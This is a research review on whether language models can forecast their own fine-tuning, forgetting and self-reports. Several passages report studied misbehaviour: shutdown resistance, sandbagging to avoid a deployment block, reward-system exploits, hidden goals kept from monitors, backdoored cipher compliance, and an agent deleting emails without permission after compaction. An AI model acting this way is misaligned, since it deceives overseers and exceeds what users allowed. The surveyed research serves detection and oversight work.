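In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets, many of which look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples of 64 datasets and chose which of eight side effects each would have. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6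 Sol was right 86% of the time.

Chance is so high because most datasets had several of the eight effects, and naming any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often answered that the model would resist shutdown. This was true of about two thirds of the datasets, so always giving that answer would have scored about as well as the researchers did. A stricter score counts only the effect that Ye and colleagues designed the dataset to produce. GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on that score, with 57% correct against the researchers' 21% and 12.5% for chance. These datasets could also provide the test that the Anthropic Fellows method still lacks, because their side effects appear in models as small as 1.7 billion parameters.

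A forecast can also be right on one measure of misalignment and wrong on another. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that reported rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and may not distinguish bad behaviour from a loss of ability. They compared eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in conversation. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually did better on these questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

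A forecaster also needs to know the training method, not just the training examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how far a trained persona carries over to new tasks depends partly on which layers of the network the developer updates.

### Does a model have an advantage in forecasting its own training?

The first row of Chen and colleagues' table reports the most direct test so far. Each of the five held-back models received the same prompt as the outside forecasters, but was asked about its own fine-tuning. The AUC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. These models, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, are weaker than the outside forecasters, which also did poorly. As the researchers say, the result may show only that the task is hard. A fairer comparison would have equally capable models forecast each other's fine-tuning as well as their own, as Binder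 and colleagues did for single answers. The Anthropic Fellows experiments didn't include this control either, so a different model trained on the same outcomes might have forecast them just as well.

Even with that control, self-knowledge might have added little on these questions. The choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. The model's existing rate of bad answers did not predict the outcome by itself (AUC 0.410), so even perfect knowledge of its present tendencies would not have shown the model which ones training would strengthen.

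Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that an outsider who knows what a dataset did to one model can usually predict what it will do to another. They found their datasets by training one small model, then trained five others on the same data. For 72% of the datasets, all five showed the intended side effect.

The exceptions are mostly among the surprising datasets. Side effects that three language models had all correctly guessed from the data appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those that all three had missed. A model's own reaction to the data might therefore be most informative in the cases that are hardest for outsiders to predict. But many of the effects are small, and some don't reappear when researchers retrain the same model on the same data, so part of the difference may be noise.

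Training a model to predict how further training will change it may itself change the model. The Anthropic Fellows forecaster learned how fine-tuning affects the original model, which now differs slightly from the forecaster. Blandfort and Pawar met this problem when they fine-tuned models to predict their own current behaviour. The less a model's behaviour shifted during that training, the more accurate its predictions were.

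## Can a model predict what it will forget?

Fine-tuning a model can erase some of what it already knows. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers ask a model which facts it will lose, fine-tune it, and then check its predictions. The closest evidence comes from models that predict people's memory and from separate programs that predict what a network will forget.

### Rating sentences for human memory

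*Judgment of Learning* (Huff and Ulakci, 2024) had GPT models rate how memorable sentences were, then tested people's memory of them. Liu and colleagues' survey, however, describes the study as a test of whether GPT models can predict their own future memory. The study used 45 "garden-path" sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each followed an introductory sentence that either fitted it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf").

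Each of the 78 people in the final sample read 22 pairs and rated how memorable each garden-path sentence was from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 such sentences without the introductions, half of them new, and had to pick out the ones they had read. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for the same ratings, 100 times for each pair. They calculated how steeply people's recognition rose with each set of ratings. A slope of 0 means the ratings had no relationship with what people remembered.

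| Source of the ratings | Slope, fitting introduction (95% interval) | Slope, unfitting introduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 0.167 (0.018 to 0.316) | 0.104 (0.005 to 0.202) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.013 (−0.147 to 0.172) | 0.044 (−0.087 to 0.175) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.026 (−0.143 to 0.194) | 0.016 (−0.108 to 0.139) |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 (−0.159 to 0.248) | 0.027 (−0.090 to 0.143) |

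People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, while the models' ratings did not reliably do so. But all six of the models' intervals include the slope for people's own ratings, so the models may have done just as well. The data therefore don't establish Huff and Ulakci's conclusion that this kind of item-by-item monitoring is uniquely human.

The comparison also favoured the people because they were rating their own memories and might have noticed, for example, that they had barely taken in a sentence. A fairer test would use one person's ratings to predict another person's recognition, as Koriat did with pairs of students. The models' prompt also didn't specify what kind of memory test people would take. All three models date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

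Whatever the right conclusion about human memory, the study has little bearing on whether a model can predict its own forgetting. The models rated the sentences with the text still in the prompt and were not tested on them later.

### Which old answers will an update spoil?

Outside programs can partly predict what a network will forget. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) took language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and corrected their mistakes one at a time by briefly training them on the right answer. After each correction, they tested the model on questions from 36 older tasks that it had previously answered correctly. It usually got between 1% and 10% of them wrong.

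The losses can look arbitrary. When the researchers corrected a FLAN-T5 model's answer to a question about research methods, it began to misjudge whether two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. The correction had lowered the model's scores for the words "not" and "duplicates". This didn't matter for the research question, where neither word was a likely answer, but part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words were almost tied. Before the correction, "duplicates" scored −2.23 and "not" scored −2.30. Afterward, "duplicates" scored −2.63 and "not" scored −2.56.

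Jin and Ren's best predictor learns to represent each example as a vector, then calculates

chance of forgetting = σ(*h*<sub>old</sub> · *h*<sub>new</sub> + *b*<sub>old</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>old</sub> and *h*<sub>new</sub> are the vectors for the old example and the correction. Their product is large when learning the correction tends to make the model forget the old example. The term *b*<sub>old</sub> reflects how often the model forgot the old example after earlier corrections, and σ converts the total into a probability. A simpler baseline ignores the current correction and predicts that the model will forget any example it often forgot after earlier ones. The table gives F1 scores (100 is perfect), which are high only if a predictor finds most of the forgotten examples and raises few false alarms.

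| Model and what the correction changed | Baseline | Full predictor |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, an adapter | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, an adapter | 41.4 | 43.0 |

On the FLAN-T5 models, information about what the model was about to learn improved the forecast by only 2 to 5 points. Much of the program's success therefore came from identifying answers that are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. The full predictor's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of correction. With BART0, it beat the baseline by about 15 points on tasks like those it had trained on, but by only 4 on new ones.

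Even an imperfect forecast is useful, because a developer can mix the old examples the model is likely to forget into the new training. When Jin and Ren corrected many of BART0's mistakes one after another, its accuracy on old examples fell by 9.3%. Mixing in random old examples reduced the drop to 5.8%, and mixing in the ones the forecasting program predicted BART0 would forget reduced it to 1.6%.

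Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found a likely source of this fragility in image classifiers. They trained ten networks to recognise half of the categories in a set of pictures, then trained them on the other half. A picture's learning speed was the share of training rounds after which the network classified it correctly, so a picture that a network got right from the 11th of 100 rounds onward had a speed of 0.90. Networks tended to remember pictures they had learned quickly and forget those they had learned slowly.

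The reported correlation between learning speed and remembering is .995, but it seems to come from averages over groups of pictures. It therefore exaggerates how well speed predicts whether a single picture will be remembered. The researchers also didn't test language models.

If language models follow the same pattern, a developer could use the training log to identify which facts a model is likely to forget. A model has no access to that log, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model's internal activity reflects how heavily and how recently it trained on something. A model that could use such a signal might be able to predict which facts it is most likely to forget, much as students could predict which word pairs they were more likely to remember.

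### The amount lost depends on what comes next

A model can't predict how many fragile facts it will lose just by identifying them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating the same statement or through 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if it had learned them all by repetition, and 46% if it had learned them all from varied examples.

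The varied examples might have made each fact more durable or done less damage to earlier facts. To find out which, the researchers taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more by either method. They repeated this with 24 different starting facts.

| How the model learned the first fact | Retention after ten repeated statements | Retention after ten facts taught with varied examples |
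|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention of the first fact changed by about 38 percentage points depending on how the model learned the later facts, but how it learned the first fact made no clear difference. The change may be partly because repeating one sentence alters the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, a difference the experiment did not control for.

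Even complete information about its current weights therefore wouldn't let a model predict whether it would retain 8% or 46% of these facts. It would also need information about what training was coming and what such training does. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can greatly reduce forgetting by including text like the original training data in the fine-tuning, provided the model has enough capacity, and that the model can generate this text itself. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

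### Lost or only out of reach?

A fact that a model seems to have forgotten may still be in its weights. After O'Neill and colleagues had taught the model all twenty facts by repetition, it failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In those cases, it still assigned a plain statement of the fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. Typically, 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so newer facts seem to have interfered. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they didn't show that the right answers could be recovered.

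In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did recover answers. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. When they did the same at the end of the new training, accuracy reached 96%. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so the model must have retained them. Zheng and colleagues think the model had stopped applying its knowledge to this kind of question.

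They found something similar with safety training. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, a Llama 2 chat model went from resisting all the harmful requests in a test to resisting none. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests brought the share it resisted back to about 99%.

Palit and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned it on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts it had answered correctly. In one version, the new facts assigned real companies, cities, countries and languages to invented people at random. Recall of the old facts fell, recovered and declined again, as in their small model. In the other version, the new facts concerned the manufacturers of real products, and recall never recovered. But when the researchers removed the largest single component of the change fine-tuning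 had made to each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts.

The difference probably arises because a product gives a clue to its manufacturer, but an invented name doesn't help the model guess an employer. A general shift toward the new kind of answer keeps helping the model with products, so training doesn't reverse it, but the shift stops helping with invented people once the model has to learn each fact separately. In that case, a forecast that the model will do worse after 2,000 steps than after 200 could be wrong even if training slowly erases its knowledge.

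The two kinds of loss also depend differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the time before a model stopped producing the dropped grammar rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time before it stopped understanding them was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the rate would therefore double the time to the first loss but quadruple the time to the second. They found a similar gap between the two losses in a model that learned two languages and then trained on only one.

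### Choosing what to keep

A model can have some control over which text in its context it forgets. When a long task approaches the context limit, software often has a model write a summary that replaces the earlier text, a step called compaction. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless the software keeps a copy. To write a good summary, it has to predict what it will need later. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, identify the same problem as a common weakness of memory-saving methods, which discard information before anyone knows what question will require it.

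In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

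The researchers then tested several compaction methods on long chats, tool use and research tasks. On average, they kept only 17% of such instructions. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. The summarising model kept more when prompted to look for these instructions, but still fewer than 40% in long chats. A separate program that listed the instructions and added them to the summary kept more than 90%.

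*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) let seven recent models decide when to shorten their context and what to keep. In sessions of more than 100 turns, the models worked through programming tasks while the researchers planted facts and later asked about them. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised its history three or four times per session, always at the end of a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only one of three sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. The models recalled the planted facts almost perfectly, whether or not they had shortened their context.

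These results look much better than Wang and colleagues', but the task was easier in two ways. The prompt told the models to keep standing instructions and facts from the user, so they didn't have to work out what was worth keeping. The researchers' example of a standing instruction was to end every reply with a certain line, so the model's own recent replies would have reminded it. By contrast, an instruction to ask before deleting emails might not come up for hours. Recall was also nearly perfect in every condition, so the experiment can't show which models are better at choosing what to keep.

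Neither experiment asked a model to state what it would no longer be able to answer. Researchers could do this by having a model summarize its history and then, with the full history still visible, rate its chance of answering each of a set of questions from the summary alone. The model needs the full history because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, it can't detect errors from the shortened context alone. Comparing its ratings with those of a second model given the same history and summary would show whether the first had any advantage in judging its own future answers. Good ratings would probably require only a careful comparison of two texts, so this would be much easier than predicting what the model will lose from its weights.

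### A proposed retention experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It adapts the study in which Haifa students expected to recall as much after a week as they would immediately, but replaces the delay with further training.

1. Fine-tune a model on 200 invented facts, choosing at random how much practice it gets on each.
2. For each fact, ask for the probability that the model will answer a question about it correctly after a stated amount of further training on a stated kind of data. Ask once with only the question and once with the answer in view.
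3. Make identical copies of the model. Leave one as it is, and train the others on new facts for 200 or 2,000 steps.
4. Put the questions to each copy and compare the results with the predictions.
5. Give an outside predictor the facts, the amount of practice on each and the plan for further training, and have it make the same predictions.

If researchers choose the practice at random, a model can't predict well just by recognising which facts are easy for anyone. Showing the model the answer while asking for its prediction tests for the foresight bias that Koriat and Bjork found in students. Answering doesn't change a model's weights, so researchers can ask about each length of training in a separate conversation without one prediction affecting the next.

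Suppose the averages come out like this:

| | No further training | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual recall | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Model's prediction, question only | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| Model's prediction, answer in view | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Outside predictor | 88% | 62% | 35% |

Given only the question, the model would slightly underestimate its present recall but overestimate its recall after 2,000 more training steps by 48 points. Seeing the answer would increase that overestimate to 63 points. This would be the same mistake the students made. If the model had correctly predicted lower recall after more training, however, general knowledge of how networks forget could explain it.

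Self-knowledge would be more likely to show in the predictions for individual facts. Suppose the model sees only each question and predicts whether it will recall the answer after 2,000 training steps. It gives 100 facts a 90% chance and another 100 a 66% chance. The trained copy recalls 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. Pairing recalled facts with unrecalled facts from the other group gives 40 × 80 = 3,200 concordant pairs, in which the recalled fact had the higher prediction, and 20 × 60 = 1,200 discordant pairs, in which it had the lower one. The resulting gamma is .45.

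The outside predictor also divides the facts into two groups of 100, mainly by amount of practice, and the copy recalls 45 of its high group and 15 of its low group. That gives 3,825 concordant and 825 discordant pairs, for a gamma of .65. The outsider is better overall, but the model may still know something that the outsider doesn't. To check, compare facts that the outsider rated the same:

| Outsider's rating | Model's rating | Facts | Recalled after 2,000 steps |
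|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| High | Low | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Low | High | 40 | 7 (18%) |
| Low | Low | 60 | 8 (13%) |

Among the facts that the outsider expected to last, the copy recalls 55% of those the model also rated highly, but only 30% of the others. A developer could improve the forecast by using both the outsider's predictions and the model's ratings. The next step would be to give the outsider better information, such as how quickly the model learned each fact and how much probability it now assigns to the answer. If the model's ratings then no longer improved the forecast, the developer could get the same information from the training log and the network's outputs without asking for a self-report.

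A stricter version would train two copies of the same starting model on the same facts but with different random amounts of practice. Each copy would predict what it would forget and what the other would forget. If each predicted its own forgetting better, the difference couldn't come from a better general theory of forgetting, because both copies would start with the same theory.

The experiment should also vary the kind of later training, because O'Neill and colleagues found that it strongly affected retention. If a model gives the same prediction for repeated statements and varied examples, its predictions leave out the largest influence in their experiment. Finally, researchers should briefly retrain the model on other facts and then retest the facts that seemed lost, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the model had been confident that it would retain the facts that return, it would have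 been wrong about what it could answer before the retraining but right about what it still stored.

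## Can accurate self-report be trained without changing what is reported?

Training a model to report on itself more accurately changes its weights, which also produce the behaviour it is supposed to report. Asking it questions without training leaves the weights unchanged. Similarly, people can alter a memory by judging it. Developers have trained models to predict whether they will answer correctly, to describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, and to report afterwards what they did wrong.

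### Predicting one's own accuracy

A model could learn to predict its accuracy by using information its network already contains, such as how strongly it favours one answer. It could also learn from its marked results, as an outsider could, that it is good at arithmetic and poor at medicine. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer found in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) that models do both.

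They trained ten small open-weight models to predict the probability they would give to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of the training. When the researchers asked the untrained models for a number, the answers had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the trained models made their predictions through an added numerical output, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work, while the untrained models wrote theirs as text.

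To find out what the models had learned, the researchers also compared the predictions with the consistency of each model's answers:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if the first option is right and 1% otherwise.

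On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialities than those used in training. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency.

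The models also learned to track consistency earlier in training. That makes sense if they already contain a signal for consistency and training only has to connect it to the output. Tracking accuracy took longer and worked only on questions similar to those the models had trained on.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also concludes that training connects an existing signal to the model's reports. It compares the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B states with how divided the model is between the options when it answers directly. The two matched better than chance before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning improved the match. Training on a different task, in which the model only had to choose between answering a question and delegating it, also improved the match. When the researchers altered the relevant directions in the model's internal activity, its confidence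 reports changed but its accuracy mostly didn't.

That last result is better evidence of a connection than a correlation would be. But the reports are compared with the model's own uncertainty, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer and reports that certainty scores well. Training of this kind seems to help a model report uncertainty it already has, but it does little about confident mistakes, except on subjects where the model has trained on its own results. The same may be true of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, which ties a model's self-assessment to its knowledge. The method reportedly works in many settings outside its training, but so would one that relied on a general signal like consistency.

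### One adapter for hundreds of models

If researchers train a model on a description of its own habit, it may simply repeat the description. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got round this by training a single adapter on many models with different habits, then testing it on models it had never been attached to. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Prompt the original model to behave in a certain way, such as playing down fire risks, and collect its responses. Fine-tune a copy on the responses without the prompt, so that the copy acquires the habit. The researchers made nearly 700 such copies, some with harmless habits and some with habits that appear only after a trigger.
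2. Write a first-person description of each habit. This is the correct answer to general questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?"
3. Attach the same new adapter to one copy after another, and train it to produce the right description for each. The copies' own weights stay frozen.
4. Collect reports from copies held back from step 3, have another model score them for accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.
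5. Attach the adapter to an unfamiliar model fine-tuned from the same original, and ask the general questions.

The questions don't reveal which habit a copy has, so the adapter has to draw on something in the copy itself. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses each copy's weights as θ<sub>*i*</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>*i*</sub>, where θ<sub>0</sub> is the original weights and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the change from fine-tuning. The adapter is meant to make the model describe τ<sub>*i*</sub> in words.

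Shenoy and colleagues tested it on models whose training differed greatly from that of the copies:

| Models tested | Measure | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models with a hidden behaviour, trained not to admit it | An investigating AI agent gets it right in one of ten guesses | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to obey harmful requests written in cipher | One of five guesses is right | 57.8% | – |
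| A model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward system | Habits admitted over 100 questions | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that deliberately underperform | Share of answers that claim underperformance | 33.0% | 15.8% for other misbehaving models |

For 50 of the 56 models in the first row, the adapter produced a correct description at least once. It often identified a symptom but missed its cause. The cipher models reported that they complied with harmful requests but didn't mention a cipher, and the model with 52 habits never reported that it was trying to score well with the reward system.

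If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, then at the rates in the last row, only about 19% of answers claiming underperformance would come from such models. Comparing rates over many answers is more informative than relying on a single answer, but the researchers had no harmless 70-billion-parameter model to use as a control.

The researchers acknowledge that false alarms are common. The adapter tends to report the habits it was trained on even when it is attached to a model that doesn't have them. Including copies with harmless, helpful roles in the training examples also reduced the average rate of correct reports on the 56 models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the adapter had learned to expect harmless habits.

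In a separate test, Kutsyk and Zieliński tried an introspection adapter on seven behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the adapter failed to detect the behaviour, more than 95% of its reports described some other behaviour that the model didn't have.

There is good evidence that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a very small adapter in one layer did 69% as well as the full one. Even a single fixed vector, the same for every model, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. One vector can't contain descriptions of hundreds of habits, so the details must come from the models. This doesn't show that a model observes its own behaviour, because the change that produces a habit may also shape the model's self-description directly.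 Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

### Rewarding an honest admission

Unlike an introspection adapter, which reports a general habit, a confession, as OpenAI uses the word, reports on one answer the model has just given. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a further message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report for honesty alone. If the model cheated and admits it, the admission earns a reward and the answer keeps any reward it already earned.

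In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of the cases where it broke them.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly, because the truth is usually easier to defend than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming test honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the model then has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of its confession by denying it cheated, admitting it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.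 This is likely when the model can point to the line where it cheated.

One experiment trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, in which it reported its own violations, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

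The argument is weaker when a model claims to have done nothing wrong, because the judge then has to check the whole answer instead of just the fault the model admitted. A model that learned which faults the judge would miss could earn the honesty reward without reporting them.

Training also worked unevenly. It generally made the model more likely to say that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. But confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have stopped its deployment.

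Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got GPT-4.1 to admit secret goals after very simple training. They fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. The model gave a false answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were much cheaper, and told it to keep the goal confidential.

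When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time and made false admissions at most 1% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The researchers found no significant change in how often the model carried out its secret goals or escaped detection by a monitor. But when a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the fine-tuned model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72% for the original model. This may have made it more likely to break the instruction to keep the secret, though the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

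The method also depended on teaching the model to make mistakes. When the researchers supplied the false answers and trained the model only to admit them, it later revealed no details of its secret goals. The admissions had to match what the model believed. When the researchers used hard questions that the model always got wrong, training it to call those answers false mostly removed the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it.

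In both projects, the model could read what it was confessing to, because its answer or its secret instructions were in the context. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for goals a model has acquired in training, which it may be unable to put into words. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 implanted behaviours and found that confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted behaviour also "confessed" to goals such as maximising engagement and collecting data, with details that depended largely on the question.

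### The moving target

A developer might instead measure how a model behaves and train it to report the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They measured each model's bias towards "yes", which is how much more readily it endorsed a trait when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no", since models differ a good deal in this bias. They then trained each model to predict how often it would say yes to a set of questions, and measured its behaviour again. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured bias on 40 categories left out of training.

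| Model | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Average change in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, some much better and others somewhat, but the training also changed that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained models, especially Llama, partly describe how they behaved before training. The correlations don't clearly support this, because only Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, and Llama's fitted the new behaviour better. DeepSeek changed least but had the lowest correlation, so the models that changed least did not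 always predict best.

A correlation can miss the problem because it measures whether predictions rise and fall with behaviour (resolution), not whether they match it (calibration). Suppose a model learns to report its rates of 40%, 60% and 80% for three kinds of question, but the training lowers each real rate by 20 points. Its predictions still correlate perfectly with its behaviour, but each is 20 points too high. The evidence that training shifts behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether the model describes itself as it was before or after training.

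The improvement was also narrow. After the training, Gemma's direct self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41 in correlation. But a forecast of Gemma's behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The other three models gained less, and there was no consistent improvement on sycophancy or ordinary test performance.

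Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict single answers, following Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict one answer apparently doesn't teach a model how often it does something.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a case in which reports do follow the moving target. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint and trained it to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations came from the original model's behaviour and stayed the same throughout. The training also penalised changes in behaviour:

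training loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model's behaviour still shifted a little, so for some questions the fixed explanation was no longer true of the trained model. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though training had taught it the fixed explanation. The figures were 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

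One possible reason is that the model had learned to explain its answer using the same internal processes that produce it. When the researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question to another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This suggests that fixed examples don't necessarily produce outdated reports if the behaviour stays close to those examples during training. But each explanation concerned a single answer, so sharing processes in this way may not work for the rates that Blandfort and Pawar studied.

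### Measuring again or leaving the model frozen

One remedy for outdated training data is to measure the trained model's behaviour, retrain the original model on the new results, and repeat until the behaviour stops changing. As an invented example, suppose a model gives in to 30% of users who push back, and training it to report a rate of *r*% changes its real rate to (14 + 0.2*r*)%. Training it to report 30% lowers the real rate to 20%. Training the original model to report 20% gives a real rate of 18%, and training it to report 18% gives 17.6%. The gap between report and behaviour shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2 and then to 0.4.

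The gap shrinks because the report has only a weak effect on the behaviour. If each extra point in the report moved the real rate by more than a point, every round would widen the gap. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Repetition also wouldn't broaden the model's knowledge, because each round teaches only rates that someone has already measured and the developer could look up.

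The alternative is to leave the model frozen and train a separate adapter that is switched on only for reports. Yax and colleagues' models could no longer answer the questions at all with the adapter on, but switching it off restored the original models, so the accuracy they had learned to predict hadn't changed.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, SAR, uses a separate reporting adapter for each model. They record the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and take the difference between the two as the direction of the new behaviour. They train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second part of the training stops the model from acting out the behaviour, for example by replying in French when it should say that it sometimes switches to French.

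The method worked to some extent on all seven behaviours, including those the introspection adapter had missed, and produced about half as many false reports. When the researchers let the model's fine-tuned weights change during training, the correct reports disappeared. The method needs the fine-tuning data, though, and an auditor who has that data could also read it. Kutsyk and Zieliński answer that the reports described wider misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the data alone.

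Freezing the model protects its behaviour, but the report may not describe that behaviour, because the adapter also changes the internal activity the report comes from. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report their activity on a piece of text, tests a way to avoid this. The adapter is off while the model reads the text and on only for the rest of the prompt, so the activity to be reported is the original model's. The model might still produce the right report from the text alone, so the researchers require a separate test of whether the report depends on the activity.

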